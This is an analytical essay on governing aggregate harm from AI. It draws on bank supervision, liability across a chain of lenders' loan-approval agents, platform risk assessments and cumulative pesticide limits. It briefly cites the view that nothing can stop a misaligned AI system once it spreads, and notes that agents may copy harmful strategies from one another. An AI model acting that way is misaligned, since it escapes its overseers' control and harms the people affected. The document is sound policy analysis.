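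Anthropic described a more general method in 2024. Its system, Clio, uses a language model to summarise conversations without personal details and to group similar ones together. Analysts then read descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. In one case, this revealed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The pattern across accounts broke Anthropic's rules even though the individual conversations did not.

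This is direct evidence that examining total use can reveal a problem that case-by-case review misses. Examining total use works best for behaviour that leaves a recognisable pattern in the text. But if thousands of people follow the same poor investment advice, the harm occurs in the market, and the developer may see only ordinary conversations.

Developers also choose what to study and what to publish, and each sees only its own users. A spammer who divides the work among three companies' chatbots may look insignificant to each. Banks have a similar problem with customers who borrow from several lenders, and many countries have credit registers that combine the records. A register of AI conversations would seriously threaten privacy, so a safer version would combine only counts of agreed categories of misuse or harm.

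### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

Banks measure losses in money, but the harms of AI have no common unit. Mehta's weighted training operations measure a system's scale rather than the damage it does, so they do not provide one.

Capital is also unusually flexible, because a pound of it absorbs a pound of loss from any cause, including one nobody foresaw. Safety testing reduces only the risks that testers think to look for, and it cannot pay for damage afterwards. Nagaraj and Lee say that AI agents have no equivalent of capital. Mehta adds that there is no lender of last resort. A central bank can supply money to stop a panic, but no institution can do the equivalent once a misaligned AI system has spread.

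Authorities also have much weaker data on AI developers than on banks. Auditors can check a bank's accounts, and the prices of its shares and bonds move as its prospects change. Mehta points out that AI capability has no balance sheet to audit and no comparable market signal. Supervisors needed decades of regular reporting before they could measure how closely the largest banks were connected, and nobody yet collects the equivalent information about AI developers.

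These objections apply less to AI used within finance. If trading agents all sell at once, the losses are financial, and banks' capital can absorb some of them. The firms also already report to supervisors. The Bank of England is therefore much better placed to run these exercises than an authority that wanted to run them for hiring software or chatbots.

But even financial supervisors have to deal with the speed of AI, which can advance considerably in a few months, while credit booms take years to develop. Breeden cited estimates that the length of software tasks the latest models can complete was doubling about every four months in 2024. The Bank's 2026 operational test began in April and will report in summer 2027, around 15 months later. At that rate, models would by then be able to complete tasks about 13 times as long as when the test began. Smaller, more frequent exercises would keep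 up better, though they would cover fewer firms or examine them in less detail.

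## Who should answer for aggregate harm, and should the law add new duties?

Joint tests and sector-wide monitoring can show that a harm is building up, but someone still needs to have a duty to prevent it, and perhaps to pay for it. Liability usually requires that a party did something wrong, but aggregate harm can occur even when no party did.

### Two loans in one afternoon

Suppose a company provides a language model to two lenders. Each lender uses it to run an agent that approves small loans, and both advertise on the same comparison platform. The rules allow a lender to approve a loan only if the borrower's known repayments, including the new ones, stay below 25% of take-home pay.

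A borrower who takes home £2,000 a month accepts two loans in one afternoon, each with monthly repayments of £450. Both lenders check the national credit register, but it only updates overnight, so neither sees any other debt. Each loan takes 22.5% of the borrower's pay, so each is lawful, but together they take 45%. The lenders' AI agents run on the same model and tend to approve the same people, so thousands of borrowers end up in this position.

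To win a negligence claim, a borrower would generally have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. But the provider described its model's limits accurately, the lenders followed the rule, and the platform displayed both offers correctly. A court might even put some of the blame on the borrower. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that a failure can arise from choices along the supply chain that are each reasonable, leaving no party fully morally responsible.

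Courts already have ways to divide a loss. Under joint and several liability, for example, an injured person can recover the whole amount from one liable party, which can then seek contributions from the others. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that debates about AI have neglected these tools for lack of a principled way to untangle the interactions that cause harm. It suggests asking at what point the interaction between a person and an AI system departed from the task the person authorised. This test would help when an agent exceeds its instructions, but neither lending agent did. The tools for dividing a loss are also of little use until a court has found somebody liable.

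Fault can depend on what firms know. Once lenders know that people borrow twice in a day, a lender that does nothing about it may be careless. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly notes that evidence of negligent policies could change how blame is divided. Tying fault to knowledge gives firms a reason to correct known problems, but only after people have lost money and somebody has connected their cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices.

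Another option is to treat a group of agents as a single party. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites the precedent of company law, which holds a firm liable instead of its individual employees. The comparison works well when one organisation runs all the agents. Two competing lenders and a platform have no common management or assets, so a court would still have to decide who pays.

### Four candidates

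**The model provider** can improve every product that uses a model by changing the model once. The provider also knows most about the model's weaknesses, so it is best placed to correct them if, for instance, the model overestimates what freelancers can afford. But the provider doesn't see the loans, and a duty to watch for people borrowing from two lenders would require it to collect confidential data about the lenders' customers. It could do nothing about a third lender that uses a different model.

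**The deployer**, here each lender, chose to use the agent and profits from it. Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the business that uses an AI system. They describe how the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument. This is a good reason not to accept an agent's autonomy as an excuse, but it doesn't follow that one lender should pay for the effects of a competitor's loan that it could not have known about.

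**The platform operator** can see both applications. It could delay the second until the register updates, while neither lender would know to do so. The case for involving platforms is even stronger where agents deal directly with one another. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) observe in *Operational Agency* that an agent on such a platform may adopt harmful strategies from thousands of others, so that nobody can trace its conduct to one person's choices. But borrowers can avoid the platform by going directly to the lenders, and some aggregate harms involve no platform. For example, the employers that all reject the same applicant may not share one.

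The operator's legal duties may also be too narrow. When Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, investigated the Grok images, it could examine whether X had protected its users from illegal images on the platform. According to Reed and colleagues, Ofcom's powers did not cover the separate Grok service's creation of such images.

**A public authority** could combine records from every lender and set a limit without proving that anyone was careless. It is the only candidate that can act when no firm has enough information or control, but it may lack the expertise. Reed and colleagues suggest that only staff at the major AI providers may have enough, and that the law might require those companies to do the analysis. The companies would then be assessing the risks of their own products, so the authority would still need people who could check the work. The authority also would not compensate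 anyone unless lawmakers created a fund.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to hold either an AI agent or an entity associated with it, such as its owner, accountable. This might help when nobody can identify an agent's owner, but it would add little in the loan example, where both owners are known.

In that example, the best answer is to divide the work. The authority could require a register that updates immediately, lenders would have to check it before each loan, and the platform would pass on applications in progress. The provider would answer for flaws it had failed to disclose. A lender that skipped the check would be at fault in the ordinary way. Somebody has to study the aggregate harm first, but that study can lead to a duty that an inspector can check at one firm.

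### A joint assessment of models and platforms

Hacker and colleagues propose a "reciprocal risk analysis" that would combine assessments under the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act (DSA). A company would examine how adding an AI model changes a platform's existing risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and which risks arise only from the combination.

They use Microsoft's search engine Bing as an example. An assessment of its chatbot should cover the model's test scores, but also how people find information through search and how many of them would see the same error. If a model produces biased text, the company might also have to stop its recommendation system from directing that text towards vulnerable people, even if users then spent less time on the service.

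This reform would address the gap in the Grok case, where none of X's annual reports assessed the chatbot. It would also make more reasonable the AI Act's presumption that a platform's DSA assessment covers the model built into the platform. But because it would only join two assessments within one service, it would not cover two lenders with separate agents or the combined effect of three social media apps on one teenager.

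### New powers for existing regulators

Reed and colleagues would instead build on the regulators that already supervise particular activities, such as finance, data protection and online content. Their research had funding from Microsoft, which sells AI and cloud services to regulated firms, although their proposals would give such suppliers more duties.

One method is to impose duties on suppliers through their contracts with regulated firms. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires financial firms that outsource important work to make sure their suppliers disclose relevant problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. Technology suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms, which is encouraging evidence that a regulator can influence companies it does not directly supervise. But AI providers will probably resist making promises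 about agents whose actions they can't predict.

A second method is to designate the most important suppliers as critical third parties, as Parliament's Treasury Committee has urged. The Treasury can do this if the failure of a company's services, separately or together, could threaten financial stability. A designated company must submit yearly self-assessments and take part in scenario tests and incident exercises.

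Reed and colleagues also want supervisors to monitor AI systems while they run, with access to logs and possibly the power to suspend a system. They cite the Mills Review, a 2026 report for the FCA, which recommended that the regulator use AI agents for supervision and look for effects of shared models that no single firm can see. Such a supervisor might notice within days that two lenders were approving the same borrowers.

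This approach can start with existing laws and staff, but it works best in sectors that have a strong regulator. Finance has one, but no comparable authority supervises every employer's hiring software. Governments may also object when another country regulates their companies, and a global AI provider could face conflicting demands from dozens of national regulators.

### One safe total for pesticides

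American pesticide regulation once had a similar gap. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Guidance on Cumulative Risk Assessment of Pesticide Chemicals* explains that assessors used to focus on one chemical and one route of exposure at a time, such as residues in food. In 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which requires the EPA to consider exposures together.

The EPA still sets a separate limit, called a *tolerance*, for each pesticide on each crop. But the statute, as reproduced on CounselStack, lets it approve a tolerance only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure". EPA's *About Pesticide Tolerances* explains that this exposure includes food, drinking water and pesticides used around the home, but not exposure at work. The agency must also consider the combined effects of chemicals that harm the body in the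 same way, and it normally adds a tenfold safety margin for infants and children.

Regulators picture the safe total as a "risk cup". Suppose existing uses of a pesticide fill 90% of the cup, and a manufacturer applies for a new use on corn that would add 15%. The new use would be harmless alone, but it would bring the total to 105%, so the EPA would have to refuse it or reduce other uses. NASD's *Organophosphates and the Risk Cup* (1999), an article by the environmental health researcher Richard Fenske, describes a real reduction. The EPA cut the amount of the insecticide azinphos-methyl that growers could apply to apples from 12 pounds per acre to nine.

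The law assigns a manageable task to each party. A manufacturer applying for a tolerance must report exposure from tolerances already granted. The EPA adds up the exposures and must change or revoke any tolerance it finds unsafe. A corn farmer has to comply only with the rules for corn, and nobody has to prove which farmer's residue made a child ill.

Exposure to organophosphates, a group of insecticides that attack the nervous system, fell after the law changed, but it is uncertain how much of the fall the law caused. Clune, Ryan and Barr (2012), in *Have Regulatory Efforts to Reduce Organophosphorus Insecticide Exposures Been Effective?*, found that median concentrations of organophosphate traces in adults' urine fell by more than half between 1988–1994 and 2003–2004. The earlier sample had only 197 people and did not represent the whole population, and consumers may have been turning away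 from these chemicals anyway. But traces of the kind left by two insecticides that manufacturers had withdrawn from most home use fell further than the others, which suggests that the restrictions helped.

A financial regulator could use the same design for loans by capping each borrower's total repayments at 30% of take-home pay and requiring every lender to check how much of that limit remained. This would work because repayments are all measured in money, whereas many harms from AI have no common unit. Even for pesticides, the EPA has completed combined assessments for only five groups of chemicals, according to its *Cumulative Assessment of Risk from Pesticides*.

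A shared limit would also help mainly with harm that accumulates. It would do much less about correlated failures, or about trading agents, which, unlike pesticide residues on apples and corn, react to one another.

### What the pesticide case shows about discretion and delay

Critics of systemic-risk duties worry that vague terms give officials too much power. Hacker and colleagues cite Palumbo's constitutional objection that EU digital law leaves more to political judgement than financial regulation does, where regulators work with relatively explicit mandates and indicators. They also cite Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who argue that experts from different fields can describe the same systemic risk in incompatible ways, and that there is no principled method for choosing between them.

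A numerical standard reduces this discretion but does not remove it. In 2020, the EPA found that 11 uses of the insecticide chlorpyrifos would probably be safe if it ended the others. Among cherry growers, only those in Michigan could have continued to use it. Other combinations of uses might also have met the standard, so the agency had to decide who would get a share of the allowable exposure.

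Courts can check such decisions, though slowly. In 2007, environmental groups asked the EPA to revoke every chlorpyrifos tolerance. The agency revoked them in 2021, after a court gave it 60 days to act. A second court overturned that ban in 2023. Stras wrote for the court in *Red River Valley Sugarbeet Growers Association v. Regan* that the EPA should have considered keeping the uses that would be safe once the others ended. All the tolerances came back into force, and in December 2024, 17 years after the petition, the agency proposed revoking them for all but 11 crops (EPA, 2024). Over that time, researchers had associated early exposure with harm to children's neurological development, as Chervenak (2025) notes in *Incorrect & Pernicious*.

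The objection about discretion therefore remains strong against a general duty to prevent "systemic risk", but weaker against a limit on one measurable harm. The delay may be the bigger problem for AI, since a model can be obsolete long before a court rules on it.

### Fairness, paperwork and cost

Firms can reasonably object to answering for what they cannot see or control. Reed and colleagues cite Fraser and Suzor's argument that a responsible party needs knowledge and control at the same time. This argument is convincing against making one lender pay for another's loans, but weaker against a duty to supply data or respect a shared limit. For example, a manufacturer may lose permission to sell a pesticide because of exposure from other sources. That is a real loss, but the law does not treat the manufacturer as a wrongdoer.

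Penalties can also discourage firms from looking for problems. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence a regulator can use against the firm, while a firm that monitors little can say it didn't know about the problems. A law that required firms to share warnings could protect those that report promptly, provided they then act on the problem.

Good evidence supports the fear that assessments will become paperwork. Ofcom's review of the first year of online safety assessments, which Reed and colleagues cite, found that many providers left out important information about governance and did not clearly identify who was responsible. The Commission's cases against Temu and Meta also support this concern. Requiring another report would probably not help much. Independent measurements would help more because a regulator can check a company's account against them, as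 Clune and colleagues could compare the aims of pesticide law with what they found in people's bodies.

New duties can also burden small firms most, which is a reason to exempt them. But 200 small lenders with 0.25% of the market each would together make half of all loans, so exempting them completely could leave much of the total uncounted. The authority could exempt them from the written assessment but still count their loans, using data from the platform or the register.

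Pesticide law had a similar difficulty with minor crops, those grown on fewer than 300,000 acres in the United States, because manufacturers may have too little reason to seek approval for such small markets. The government responded with special support. EPA (2014) reports 814 new approvals for minor crops in fiscal year 1999 and 901 the year after, along with more than 550 emergency exemptions in 1999. Authorities can thus reduce the burden on small producers, but doing so requires staff time.

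AI regulators lack staff time. The EPA reports that it met a ten-year deadline for reassessing every pesticide tolerance in place in 1996, so a specialised agency can do this work on a large scale. The EU's AI Office, with a few dozen people working on AI safety, could not attempt anything comparable. Automated supervision might help, but supervisors would have to check the AI doing it. The staff shortage is a reason to start with one or two serious, measurable harms until authorities have more people.

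### Adding to component rules or replacing them

None of these proposals would abolish rules for individual systems. Hacker and colleagues want to broaden existing assessments. Reed and colleagues conclude that the foundations of current regulation, including required outcomes, guidelines and internal risk management, remain appropriate. The largest change they suggest is that regulators may have to let each firm devise its own safeguards instead of prescribing them for a whole sector. Each firm would still have to show that its safeguards work.

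Replacing component-level rules with aggregate limits would also be impractical. A lender cannot comply with a limit on total household debt until the authority translates it into a rule for each loan.
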